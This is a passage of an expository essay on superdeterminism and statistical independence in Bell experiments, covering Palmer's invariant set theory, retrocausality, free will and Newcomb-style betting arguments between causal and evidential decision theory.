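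One construction starts with a known model in which Alice's side sends Bob's side a one-bit message after she chooses her setting. It then includes the message in the hidden variables from the start. Alice's side no longer has to send anything, but she can choose only settings for which it would have sent that message. If she and Bob pick directions at random from all those possible, the dependence between settings and hidden variables is about 0.85 bits. A different model, adapted from one that exploits imperfect detectors, needs about 0.28 bits.

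Hall's model needs less than a fifteenth of a bit of dependence, according to *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (2015). A tip that raises the probability of one of two settings from 50% to 65% provides about that much information. Experiments with more particles can require considerably more dependence, as *A unifying framework for relaxations of the causal assumptions in Bell's theorem* (2014) shows for a test with three parties.

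A local theory could not reproduce all of quantum theory with only a mild bias. *Arbitrarily small amount of measurement independence is sufficient to manifest quantum nonlocality* (2014) proves that some quantum correlations have no local explanation if every combination of settings has at least some minimum probability, however small, for every value of the hidden variables. The theory would therefore have to make some combinations impossible, or nearly impossible, for some particles, much as Hall's table does. Even doing so most of the time might not be enough, since Šupić, Bancal and Brunner (2022) show in *Quantum nonlocality in presence of strong measurement dependence* that an experiment can reveal nonlocality even if something determines the settings in almost every round.

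### Why determinism is not enough

None of these correlations follows from determinism alone. Two things can share some causes in the remote past without being correlated. Suppose a teacher splits a large year group in two by whether the last digit of each pupil's phone number is odd or even. Earlier events determined every pupil's phone number and height, but the two groups will have about the same average height.

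Baas and Le Bihan make the point with a Galton board, a vertical board on which balls fall through rows of pegs, bouncing left or right, and collect in boxes at the bottom. In Newtonian mechanics, the starting state fixes every bounce. Detlef Dürr and Stefan Teufel nevertheless derived the usual statistics, in which the bounces behave like independent coin tosses, by assuming only that the universe began in a typical state. A starting state that sends every ball left at every peg is possible but extremely unusual. Bohmian mechanics is also deterministic and keeps statistical independence.

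Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, interpret statistical independence as the claim that random sampling gives representative samples. They call a theory superdeterministic if sampling systematically fails in some situations even when the method seems perfectly good. An ordinary sampling mistake does not violate independence. For example, the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million Americans in 1936 and found that 57% favoured Alf Landon for president, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The magazine had polled mostly wealthy people, and a better method would have given a better sample.

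### Three kinds of superdeterministic theory

Waegell and McQueen describe three ways this could happen. In one, a deterministic universe begins in a finely tuned state. Their example is a model by Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky in which every point of space has its own private universe. Each private universe evolves by Bohmian mechanics, without contact with the others. Each point of real space contains whatever its private universe contains at the matching location.

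If all the private universes begin exactly alike, they stay alike, and the real world looks as quantum theory predicts. The private universe at the particle source then contains a full description of Alice's and Bob's detectors, including the settings they will use. This description is part of the particles' hidden variables, so those variables cannot be independent of the settings. But nothing explains why separate universes should begin alike, and if they didn't, real space would generally be too disordered for any experiment to take place. Ciepielewski and his colleagues do not regard the model as a serious rival to the usual interpretations of quantum theory. Waegell and McQueen also question how the particles measured on one setting could differ from those measured on another, since every particle in the model has the same hidden variables.

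Sampling could also fail through a statistical fluke. Suppose that entangled particles obey the quantum correlations only half the time, at random, and that every pair anyone has measured happened to obey them. For a million pairs, the probability of this is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Waegell and McQueen think such a theory is no less plausible than one with a finely tuned beginning. But past luck is no reason to expect more, so an experimenter's next choice of setting would be correlated with the particles only if the theory also postulated that the luck will continue.

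The remaining possibility is that the laws of nature exclude some combinations of settings and particle states. To illustrate it, Waegell and McQueen imagine goblins who work no faster than light and leave no trace. The goblins could do any of these things:

- inspect the particles, then tamper with the experimenters' brains or random number generators so that nobody picks a setting that would give the game away;
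- choose both the particle states and the settings themselves;
- work out from earlier events which settings the experimenters will choose, then prepare particles to suit.

Goblins of the last sort resemble the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who fills a box according to a forecast. In each case, the goblins stand in for some less fanciful mechanism. In Sandro Donadi and Sabine Hossenfelder's model, for instance, the state of the particles at the source depends on the detector's later setting. That state gives no result for any other setting, and the model does not specify how the dependence arises. Another example is a second version of the model by Ciepielewski and his colleagues, in which the laws gradually make the private universes alike from a wide variety of typical starting states. Hall's table would also be an example if a law prevented the missing measurements.

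Baas and Le Bihan use "superdeterminism" more narrowly, for deterministic theories in which the universe has an atypical beginning. They argue that quantum laws would then depend on how the universe happened to start, because the regularities we discovered would not exist if it had started differently. This fits the view that laws merely summarise what happens, but it is awkward for philosophers who think that laws make things happen.

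### Palmer's invariant set theory

The physicist Tim Palmer has tried to give a physical reason why some combinations are impossible. *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (Hossenfelder and Palmer, 2019) describes his invariant set theory, which is based on an idea from chaos theory. The states of Edward Lorenz's weather model settle onto a fractal, a shape with gaps at every scale, and most conceivable states lie off it. Palmer supposes that the history of the whole universe lies on a similar fractal, the invariant set, and that only states on it are physically possible.

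Suppose Alice has measured a particle on one setting, and consider a world with the same hidden variables in which she used her other setting. If that world falls in a gap, the laws rule it out, and there is no fact about what she would have found. The derivation of the CHSH limit needs a value for both a and a′, so in that case it fails.

The gaps come from number theory. The theory allows only quantum states that rational numbers can describe, but an angle that is a rational number of degrees usually has an irrational cosine. For example, the cosine of 45° is √2/2. A description allowed for one measurement may therefore have no allowed counterpart for another measurement on the same particle.

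Waegell and McQueen distinguish two versions of Palmer's theory. In Palmer's 2022 paper with Jonte Hance and Hossenfelder, the invariant set is already in place before Alice and Bob choose, and it makes some pairs of settings impossible. Waegell and McQueen agree that this version is local and superdeterministic. In Palmer's 2024 version, Alice and Bob are free to choose any settings, and the invariant set takes shape "all at once" across space and time, in a way that fits their choices. Waegell and McQueen object that this version is not local, because what happens at each detector depends on the choices made at both. They also argue that it is not superdeterministic, because λ has become something like the outcome of the measurements, and we should expect outcomes to be correlated with settings.

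Palmer argues that statistical independence must fail, because λ has probability 1 given the actual settings and probability 0 given any others. Waegell and McQueen reply that this shows only that unperformed measurements have no results. If Alice could really have chosen otherwise, some earlier state must have determined what she would then have found, and her choice may well be independent of that state. Palmer's theory does not describe such a state, and someone who thinks history is determined all at once could deny that there is one. The objection that the theory is nonlocal does not depend on there being such a state, and it is harder to answer.

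### Influence that runs backward in time

Retrocausal theories explain the same correlations by letting a choice of setting influence the past. In a model that Olivier Costa de Beauregard proposed in 1976, the chain of influence zigzags. It runs from the source to Alice's detector, where she chooses a setting and gets a result. Her result then affects the source at the earlier moment when the particles set out, giving Bob's particle a matching state. Bob's particle travels to him in the ordinary way, and no step in the chain is faster than light.

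Many authors count such theories as violating statistical independence, because the state of Bob's particle at the source is correlated with a setting that Alice has yet to choose. Waegell and McQueen think we should follow causal order instead of temporal order. When Alice chooses, only the state of her own particle exists so far in the causal order, and it is independent of her choice. The state of Bob's particle comes later in that order, as an effect of her measurement. On this view the theory is not superdeterministic, and her samples are fair.

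Hossenfelder and Palmer also deny that superdeterministic models send information backward. They prefer the term "future input dependence", meaning that someone making a prediction must input the detector's future setting. We do something similar whenever we predict what will happen *if* we make a certain measurement.

For an agent who must decide what to hold fixed, these differences matter more than the label:

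| Account of the correlations | Does Alice's choice influence Bob's particle? | Are the hidden variables at the source correlated with her choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence faster than light | Yes, directly | No |
| Retrocausality | Yes, by way of the past | Yes, because her choice helps to produce them |
| Superdeterminism | No | Yes, although her choice has no effect on them |

Superdeterminism is the only view on which the particles are causally independent of her choice but probabilistically dependent on it. Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore disagree about a bet on the results, as they do about Newcomb's problem.

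### Settings chosen by stars and volunteers

Experimenters have tried to choose settings that nothing could plausibly have coordinated with the particles. They have used computer algorithms, quantum random number generators and the pixels of a digitised film. In 2017 Johannes Handsteiner and colleagues let light from stars in the Milky Way choose the settings. The results still violated the limit, and Baas and Le Bihan report that Handsteiner's team concluded that any local mechanism behind them must have acted at least about 600 years ago. A later experiment used the wavelength of light from quasars, which are very bright, distant galactic centres whose light left them billions of years ago. In the BIG Bell Test, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the settings by playing a video game.

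The starlight test excludes a local mechanism that began to coordinate the settings with the particles only within the last few centuries. It cannot exclude an older mechanism, because any two events, however far apart today, may have a common cause early enough in the history of the universe.

Hossenfelder and Palmer go further and argue that no test of this kind counts against superdeterminism. In a superdeterministic theory, a slightly different wavelength for the quasar's light might require other changes, and in that altered world the experimenters might have decided not to use the quasar at all. We tend to assume instead that the wavelength could have been slightly different while everything else stayed the same.

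Both papers are especially critical of using human choices to guarantee independence. The BIG Bell Test closes the loophole only if the volunteers' choices were independent of the particles, which is the point in dispute. Baas and Le Bihan add that even a proof of free will would not show that the choices were statistically independent of anything.

Bell tests cannot refute superdeterminism, but they make it less attractive. Experimenters have chosen measurement settings using algorithms, films, starlight and the input of 100,000 people playing a game. Superdeterminism has to explain why all of these sources, and not just one brand of random number generator, are correlated with the particles in the same way.

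### The charge of conspiracy

Many physicists think such matching looks like a conspiracy. Bell imagined a device that sets the detector by whether the millionth digit of some number is odd or even. He found it implausible that this digit would be systematically connected with anything else, let alone with the particles. But he admitted he could be wrong and promised to listen if someone produced a theory in which such connections were inevitable.

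Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that Bell's example assumes a particular measure of distance. Two worlds that differ only in a millionth digit seem very close, so it would be strange for the laws to allow one and forbid the other. But mathematicians also use p-adic measures of distance, which suit fractals better. On the 2-adic measure, two whole numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference. So 1 and 1,048,577 are very close, since they differ by 2²⁰, but two numbers that differ by 1 in the millionth decimal place are enormously far apart. If distances between possible worlds work like this, a law could allow one of Bell's two worlds and forbid the other without any fine tuning.

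Hossenfelder and Palmer also argue that a failure of statistical independence does not by itself show that a theory explains nothing. On their account, a theory explains results if it lets us calculate them more simply than by listing them. A theory that encoded every result in a specially chosen initial state would fail this test, but we can find out whether a theory does that only by studying it in detail. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that superdeterminism *must* explain nothing. It does not yet give us a theory that passes the test, and they accept that the existing approaches are at an early stage. In Gerard 't Hooft's version, for example, the universe is a grid that changes in discrete steps, and nobody yet knows how to work out which of its possible initial states are realistic.

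Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort, whose argument Waegell and McQueen discuss, trace the charge of conspiracy to a counterfactual conditional. Alice and Bob measure a batch of photon pairs with polarising filters at 0° and 30°. Suppose they had turned both filters by another 30°. Most people would expect them to have measured the same photons at different angles, but according to superdeterminism they would have measured different photons.

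Andreoletti and Vervoort think this is hard to believe only because we leave out the assumption that nature is local. In their view, we should consider the conditional "if they had turned the filters *and nature is local*, they would have measured different photons". Someone who believes in hidden variables and accepts the experimental results should probably agree with that. But it won't persuade a critic, who can accept the longer conditional, still find the shorter one incredible, and conclude that nature is not local.

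The shorter conditional means in effect that the photons depend counterfactually on the choice of angles. On Dorr's account, ordinary determinism makes microscopic details depend on choices in a similar way, but there is no reason to expect those details to differ in any useful pattern. In a superdeterministic world, they would differ in exactly the way that produces the quantum correlations.

Waegell and McQueen reject the diagnosis and offer another. They call a theory conspiratorial if it implies that the world systematically misleads experimenters. Alice and Bob have used the other angles many times on photons that seemed just like these, so all their experience suggests that they could have used those angles on this batch. If superdeterminism is true, they could not have. A new measure of distance does not change this, because the possibilities that the laws exclude will still look open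 to the experimenters.

This stems from a disagreement about what statistical independence is. Waegell and McQueen treat it as a claim about how often each hidden state turns up in actual samples, while Hossenfelder and Palmer treat it as a mathematical assumption about measurements that nobody made, since each hidden state may occur only once, with one pair of settings. On Hossenfelder and Palmer's reading, particles measured in January on one setting and in February on another need not differ statistically in their hidden variables. We only lose the ability to infer what February's particles would have done on January's setting. This reading makes superdeterminism sound less outlandish, but also makes it harder to see what evidence could count for or against it.

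They propose an experiment that measures nearly identical particles in quick succession, with a detector as small and cold as possible. If the hidden variables are details of the detector, the results should resemble one another more than quantum theory predicts. Waegell and McQueen do not find the tests proposed so far compelling. They call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" because it has neither produced confirmed predictions nor had long enough to fail.

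### Free will

In a 1985 BBC interview, Bell said that superdeterminism would involve "the complete absence of free will". Many later writers think this description caused needless confusion. Baas and Le Bihan argue that superdeterminism is no worse for free will than any other deterministic theory. Compatibilists, who think that free will is compatible with determinism, should have no special difficulty with it. Hossenfelder and Palmer compare it with the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents anyone from putting two electrons into the same state, though nobody complains that this law violates the experimenter's free will.

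Waegell and McQueen reply that whether superdeterminism threatens free will depends on the kind of compatibilism. On a classical version, Alice was free to do something else if she would have done it had she wanted to. Ordinary determinism leaves her free in this sense to measure the same photons at another angle. Superdeterminism may not leave her free to do this, because if she had wanted another angle, she would have had other photons. The same is true on some modern versions, where freedom depends on what a person with her abilities would do across a range of circumstances. On Harry Frankfurt's theory, an act is free if it comes from desires that fit with the rest of the person's psychology, so superdeterminism does not threaten Alice's freedom.

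Alice loses rather little freedom in the classical case. She can still turn the dial to whichever angle she wants, but she cannot apply a different angle to that particular batch of photons. She would lose much more if the mechanism interfered with her brain, as the goblins do after inspecting the particles. Her choice would then follow from something other than her own reasons, which most compatibilists would count as a loss of freedom whatever they think of determinism.

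### A test for theories that are not superdeterministic

Determinism alone does not undermine statistical independence, so we need another way to tell whether a given theory keeps it. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, proposes a standard based on what he calls good random sampling procedures, meaning those that people have tried many times on properties they can see without finding any unexpected correlation. If someone shuffles a pack of cards, deals two piles face down and always finds all the red cards in one of them, we should conclude that the shuffle is bad. By this standard, a theory is superdeterministic if statistical independence fails even when the sampling procedure is good.

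To meet the standard, a theory must specify a believable result for every measurement on every hidden state that occurs in the population, including measurements that nobody makes. Waegell calls a result "believable" if it is consistent with what experimenters have always observed. Hall's four kinds of pair fail because each has one combination of settings that would give a result that contradicts the observed pattern. The model avoids the conflict only because that combination never occurs with that kind of pair.

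Waegell requires each individual selection to be representative, meaning that whatever supplies the particle must not rely on any information about its state beyond how common each state is in the population. Correct overall statistics are not enough, because a goblin could pick a particle state and a matching setting in each run and still make every state and every setting turn up with its proper frequency over a long series.

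The same condition applies in reverse to the person choosing. If a setting normally comes up half the time, it must still have a probability of one half given any particular hidden state. In a superdeterministic theory, that probability might be zero for some states, and in those states the experimenter would wrongly believe she could have chosen the setting. Waegell defines a choice as free of the thing it selects when this condition holds. By this definition, a choice and a particle can be independent even if the world is deterministic and they share common causes.

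The standard is easy to apply to goblins and toy models but harder to apply to a complete deterministic theory. In such a theory, a single early state of the universe determines both the particle and the choice, so someone has to show that the connection between them carries no usable information. Waegell thinks this has not yet been shown for some well-known theories. Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation both describe the world with an entangled wave function that does not divide neatly into parts. Their defenders need to show how a particle and a choice of setting emerge from it as separate things before claiming that the two are independent.

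## Working out a bet on entangled particles

Under superdeterminism, an experimenter's choice of setting is evidence about particles that it does not influence. Cavalcanti turns this into a bet that a physicist could set up in an ordinary quantum optics laboratory, and argues that someone who follows the causal rule would bet badly.

### The formula that choices and particles share

Suppose Alice makes a choice A and gets a result a, while someone far away makes a choice B and gets a result b. If neither of them can influence the other's result, Cavalcanti takes the causal probability of getting both results to be

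sum over K of P(K) × P(a|A,K) × P(b|B,K).

A local hidden-variable theory of a Bell experiment gives

sum over λ of P(λ) × P(a|A,λ) × P(b|B,λ).

Both formulas average over background facts without conditioning on either choice, and each result depends only on those facts and the choice made nearby. With probabilities of this form, the CHSH quantity can't average more than 2.

The two formulas still mean different things. A physicist who writes P(λ) claims that the hidden variables are not correlated with the settings, and results above 2 count against her theory. A causal decision theorist who writes P(K) may be sure that K is correlated with her choice, as in Newcomb's problem, and still leave the correlation out when she compares her acts. Bell experiments therefore don't refute the causal rule, but they may allow bets on which its followers do badly.

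### Alice's game

Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red button and a green button. When she presses one, the box releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and then stops working. Bob, a game-show host, has a matching row in Brisbane, where Alice's friend Charlie presses buttons at random at the same moments. Bob multiplies the two numbers from each matching pair of boxes, averages the products for each combination of colours, and works out

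F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green),

where Alice's colour comes first. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is more than 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take $1,000. She has often watched the show, and almost everyone who plays wins.

Bob explains that every box already contains one marble of each colour. He says that whatever made the boxes somehow foresaw which buttons Alice and Charlie would press, and numbered the marbles accordingly. Nobody can find out what it foresaw and then do the opposite, because opening a box destroys both marbles and pressing one button destroys the other marble.

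In the laboratory version, the buttons are detector settings and the marbles are measurement results. Quantum theory predicts that F will be about 2.83. With a million boxes, the standard deviation of F is about 0.003, so the prediction is ten standard deviations above the winning threshold. Under the evidential rule, playing is worth almost $1,000,000.

If Alice follows the causal rule, she reasons that the numbers are already on the marbles. By Cavalcanti's formula, she should expect F to be at most 2, so she takes the $1,000. Watching more winners doesn't change her mind, because Bob's story already explains why they win.

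Cavalcanti compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem that has a million closed boxes and an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor forecasts that Alice will not take the open box, it puts $1 million in the closed box it expects her to choose. Under the causal rule, each closed box has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the prize, so choosing one is worth only $1.

That figure assumes that Alice has no idea which box she will choose. If she is already 50% sure that she will take only box 3679, she should be almost 50% sure that the money is in it. Likewise, if she has firmly decided to play and to alternate red and green, she should expect marbles that suit this sequence, so under the causal rule she should play. Her inclinations make no difference in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever they contain, but they matter in Bob's game, where some sequence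 of presses would do better than declining for almost any set of marbles. Cavalcanti's result therefore holds only if Alice has not settled on a sequence.

### Four causal accounts

Someone who knows Bell's theorem need not believe Bob's story. Cavalcanti considers four accounts of the correlations and what the causal rule advises under each:

| Account | Causal probability that F exceeds 2.8 | Advice |
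|---|---|---|
| The correlations involve no causation | Close to 0, but disputed | Decline |
| Alice's choice influences the distant result faster than light | Close to 1 | Play |
| Superdeterminism | Close to 0 | Decline |
| Alice's choice influences the particles' past | Close to 1 | Play |

In the second and fourth accounts, the causal rule includes this influence, so it agrees with quantum theory. Superdeterminism has the same structure as Bob's story, with particles in place of marbles.

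The first account is harder to assess. Cavalcanti assumes that anyone who holds it will still think an act can affect only its future light cone, and concludes that the formula applies. But the formula also requires background facts that make the two results independent of each other. Someone who thinks the correlations have no causal explanation can deny that such facts exist.

It is also unclear how this account differs from one with faster-than-light influence. Some philosophers have claimed that the standard counterfactual theories of causation imply that the results of measurements on entangled particles cause one another. Glynn and Kroedel (2015), in *Relativity, Quantum Entanglement, Counterfactuals, and Causation*, argue that a careful reading of Lewis's theory casts doubt on this claim.

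All four accounts predict the same experimental results, so Alice can't use an experiment to decide which to believe. Cavalcanti points out that if causal decision theory is correct, the bets people accept would still reveal how much they believe in each account.

### How much a small credence matters

Few people think that superdeterminism is likely. Cavalcanti argues that any credence in it above zero is enough to make a causal decision theorist bet against quantum theory. Let ε be Alice's probability for the accounts that limit F to 2. Averaging over all the accounts, she expects F to be at most

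2ε + 2√2(1 − ε).

This is below 2√2 for every positive ε, and below 2.8 when ε exceeds about 3.4%. If ε is smaller, Bob can move the winning line closer to 2√2. Cavalcanti concludes that Bob can always find a line that makes her decline.

This doesn't follow, because Alice's prize depends on how likely F is to pass the line, not on the average of F. With a million boxes, she should expect F to be either about 2.83 or at most about 2. If there are enough boxes, her probability of winning is about 1 − ε wherever Bob draws the line between those values. At ε = 3.4%, playing is worth about $966,000, compared with $1,000 for declining. She should decline only if ε is above 99.9%. In the manuscript accepted by the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Cavalcanti goes straight from the average to the bet without calculating her chance of winning.

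Bob can restore the conflict by changing the payoffs, for example by offering to sell Alice a ticket that pays F dollars, so that the average matters. She refuses a price of $2.80 if ε is above 3.4%, and for any smaller ε she refuses some price between $2.80 and $2.83.

He can also keep the winning line and change the odds. Suppose she has to risk M dollars to win $1. By the causal rule, the bet is worth

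(1 − ε) × 1 − ε × M = 1 − ε(1 + M),

which is negative when ε is above 1/(1 + M). At ε = 1%, she refuses to risk more than $99. An evidential decision theorist who trusts quantum theory and the equipment would risk far more. So Cavalcanti is right that every positive ε leads to a conflict over some bet, although the game he describes is not usually one of them.

When ε is very small, the conflict between the evidential and causal rules hardly matters in practice. Suppose that ε is one in a million and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that faulty equipment spoils the result. To win $1, the evidential rule then allows stakes of up to $999, and the causal rule allows stakes of up to about $998.

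### Ignoring far-fetched hypotheses

A referee objected that sensible people ignore extremely unlikely hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that we ignore this one because we have already judged that it would not change our decision. Anyone who gave it an appreciable probability would be irrational to drink the tea. It is also just as likely that *not* drinking it will destroy the universe, so the two possibilities cancel out.

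Superdeterminism has more in its favour than the tea hypothesis, because it reconciles the quantum results with the principle that no influence travels faster than light. Alice is already almost certain to win if the quantum probabilities are the right ones to use, so no rival account can raise her chance enough to offset the effect of superdeterminism.

Although this reply shows that Alice may not simply round ε down to zero, it doesn't show that her doubts should affect ordinary bets. A credence of one in a billion makes a difference only when she is risking about a billion times what she could win, or when the bet was already almost exactly balanced.

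### Charlie's buttons

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, find another mistake in the calculation. Because Charlie's presses are not Alice's acts, they are part of the background for her, as the marbles are. She should therefore take account of any correlation between his presses and the marbles. Cavalcanti's formula leaves out this correlation, as well as the one between the marbles and Alice's own presses.

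The size of the error depends on the superdeterministic theory. Alice still expects F to be at most 2 if the numbers are correlated only with her own presses, but she expects 2.83 and plays if they are correlated only with Charlie's. Both kinds of theory are possible, because Barrett and Gisin proved that one experimenter's settings can stay independent of the hidden variables.

Hall's model, in which the hidden variables are correlated with both sets of presses, falls in between. In the version with five kinds of pair, suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to press either button. Given Charlie's press, the kind that gives +1 on every setting still makes up 58.6% of pairs. The two kinds that one of her buttons would exclude make up 6.9% each, and the other two make up 13.8% each. By the causal rule, three of her four averages are then about 0.86 and the fourth is about 0.31. She therefore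 expects F, which is three times the first figure minus the second, to be about 2.28 when calculated from the unrounded averages. She still declines the bet, but not for the reason Cavalcanti gives.

If a machine chooses Alice's buttons, its choices are also part of the background. Under the causal rule, she should then take their correlation with the marbles into account and play, unless the correlation itself depends on her decision to use the machine. Machines choose the settings in most Bell experiments, so the conflict arises mainly when the person betting also picks the settings.

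### Ahmed and Caulton's argument

Ahmed and Caulton's own argument uses an experiment that the physicist David Mermin made popular. Entangled particles travel to two devices, each of which has three settings and displays "yes" or "no" equally often. The displays always match when the devices are on the same setting, and match 25% of the time when the settings differ. In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz describes two bets from the version in Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

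In the first bet, both devices are on setting 3, and the agent can pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they agree. She should buy it, because they are certain to agree. But suppose she thinks the causal rule must treat the two readings as independent because neither influences the other. If each device has a 50% chance of "yes", she will calculate only a 50% chance that they agree, and turn down a certain profit of 10 cents.

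She could insist that the chance of agreement is 1. If the readings are independent, with chances x and y of being "yes", the chance that they agree is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. If each reading is also independent of the other device's setting, every setting must then have a fixed reading.

This causes a problem in the second bet, where the agent puts the devices on two different settings and bets either on agreement, which pays $2, or on disagreement, which pays $1. With three settings and two possible readings, at least two settings must share a reading. The causal probabilities of agreement for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. For that pair, a bet on agreement is worth at least 67 cents and a bet on disagreement at most 67 cents, so the causal rule always permits some bet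 on agreement. In practice, agreement pays 50 cents on average and disagreement pays 75.

Ahmed and Caulton claim that conflicts of this kind arise on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, and that any credence in one of the three gives strong reason to reject causal decision theory. On all three, there is a correlation with no causal link behind it, whether between the settings and the particles' earlier state, between the two readings, or between one device's reading and the other's setting. They accept that the many-worlds interpretation does not lead to the conflict.

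### Replies from causal theorists

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, deny that Bell experiments are a kind of Newcomb problem. They say that the causal rule concerns what depends on what in nature, and that "cause" is just a convenient word for that dependence. So, on their view, if the laws of quantum theory correlate two readings, a causal decision theorist should use that correlation whether or not she calls it causal. She then buys the first ticket and bets on disagreement, as an evidential decision theorist does.

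They also find Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions inconsistent with two of the three hypotheses. One is that the readings remain correlated even given the settings and everything else about the particles. Ahmed and Caulton require a causal theorist who accepts this hypothesis to treat the readings as independent. Anyone who did so, including an evidential decision theorist, would bet against the experimental results. The same problem arises for the hypothesis that one reading is correlated with the other device's setting.

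Ahmed and Caulton foresaw that their assumptions imply a Bell inequality, which experiments violate. They answer that the chances relevant to a causal theorist may vary from one run to the next and need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues reply that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the inequality holds in each run, it also holds for the average over many runs, as long as the runs with each combination of settings are a fair sample.

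Schwarz doubts that the special kind of chance Ahmed needs makes sense. Suppose the experiment is over, and both devices were on setting 3 and show the same reading. The agent has not seen the readings and can bet that they agree. Buying the ticket does not influence the readings, so on Ahmed's approach the chance of agreement might be one half, even though they already agree. Schwarz would instead ask what chances quantum theory would assign if the agent set the devices in a certain way, and this gives the right answer to both bets.

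These replies work well if no hidden state fixes the readings in advance. They are less convincing for superdeterminism, where the runs with each combination of settings are not a fair sample. Koberinski and colleagues reply that Ahmed and Caulton's hidden variables give each measurement a fixed result whatever else anyone measures, and that a theorem by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out such theories. But Hall's model also fixes a result for every setting, and it reproduces the spin correlations in this experiment because its hidden variables are correlated with the settings.

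A causal decision theorist who believes in superdeterminism may therefore still face a real Newcomb problem. Unlike Fred with his craving, she can't escape it by examining her own motives. Cavalcanti notes that anyone who could learn the hidden variables could use them to send signals faster than light. He accepts that she can still give Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational. The bet adds a realistic example to the old dispute but gives someone who already takes both boxes no new reason to change her mind.

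### Free choices that depend on their surroundings

Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to two definitions of a free choice. An independent free choice is uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, and everything there would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. A contingent free choice requires only that the agent could have chosen differently. If she had, the past might have been different too, even though her choice does not cause the past.

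An agent who assumes independent free choice takes both boxes. Under contingent free choice, we can also assume that the predictor would have been right whatever the agent did, and she then takes only one box. Fourny considers both answers rational, given their assumptions. His approach keeps the counterfactual form of causal decision theory but allows the backtracking conditionals that most causal theorists exclude.

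Fourny applies the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma between two players who predict each other perfectly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so a player who foresaw getting 0 would defect instead. The players therefore can't both foresee an outcome in which one of them gets 0. That leaves the two outcomes where they act alike, and both players prefer the one where they cooperate. In more complicated games, he removes outcomes in the same way until one is left, or sometimes none.

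Fourny then treats a Bell experiment as a game between the physicists, who choose settings, and the universe, which "chooses" results to maximise some quantity. A result exists only for the setting a physicist actually uses. In Alice's game, only the marble she is going to release would have a number. Had she pressed the other button, that choice would also have been predictable, and the other marble would have had the number. If she reasons this way, she can expect F to be about 2.83 and should play. A two-boxer will object that this relies on backtracking, just as the argument for taking one box does.

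Fourny distinguishes this from superdeterminism, which he thinks leaves no room for free choice. On his account, choices are predictable but not determined in advance, and the agent has a "counterfactual power over the past". Compatibilists who think people can be free under superdeterminism will see less of a difference.

The theory is also incomplete. Fourny has not specified what the universe maximises, and he leaves showing that the theory reproduces the statistics of quantum experiments to later work. He suggests drawing the players' payoffs at random and comparing the resulting frequencies with the quantum ones. The theory does not yet predict the figure of 2.83, so Alice has to take it from quantum theory.

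## Deciding whether to assume independence anyway

Most people assume that the rest of the world will be the same whatever they choose, without first checking light cones, common causes and determinism. Even where this assumption is not strictly true, it shortens the calculation and suits people with limited time to think, and experimenters could not interpret their results without something like it. Some philosophers argue that anyone who deliberates is already making the assumption.

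### Dropping the distant part of the calculation

Suppose the total value of an outcome is the sum of a local part L and a distant part D. Write E_A for an average that uses the agent's probabilities for evaluating act A, whether she follows the evidential or the causal rule. She can then compare acts A and B as follows:

1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so A is worth E_A(L) + E_A(D) and B is worth E_B(L) + E_B(D).
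2. A is therefore better than B by [E_A(L) − E_B(L)] + [E_A(D) − E_B(D)].
3. If the distant part has the same expected value under both acts, the second bracket is zero, and only the local parts matter.

Step 1 holds even if the local and distant parts are correlated. Step 3 requires only equal expected values, not independence, and the agent doesn't need to know what those values are.

A small dependence may or may not change this conclusion. Suppose A is better locally by 5, but choosing A slightly lowers the probability of a distant benefit worth 10⁹.

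| Drop in probability | Expected distant loss | A's overall advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | −5 |

In general, if A is better locally by g but lowers the probability of a benefit worth V by δ, its overall advantage is g − δV. Ignoring the region is harmless only if δ is below g/V, which here is one in 200 million.

The agent cannot show that δ is small enough by measuring it, because nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. For most unforeseeable effects she can rely on symmetry instead, since she has no evidence that they favour one act over the other. But sometimes she does have such evidence. For example, skipping a five-minute safety check on a dangerous virus can only make a leak more likely, so a laboratory worker can't ignore the leak just because its probability is tiny.

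Small errors also add up. If A loses 0.1 in each of a hundred regions, each loss looks negligible beside a local gain of 5, but the total loss is 10. The agent should therefore compare the local gain with the combined effect of everything she leaves out.

### Independent regions that still matter

The distant part cancels out of a comparison between choices only if value is a sum, and on some theories it is not. According to the average view in population ethics, an outcome is better if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this makes the value of having a child depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. He thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to whether to have a child.

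To see how the dependence arises, suppose only 100 ancient Egyptians and 100 later people ever live, and the later people have an average welfare of 50. A couple could have one more child, whose welfare would be 60.

| Egyptians' average welfare | Everyone's average without the child | Everyone's average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 45.07 |
| 90 | 70 | 69.95 |

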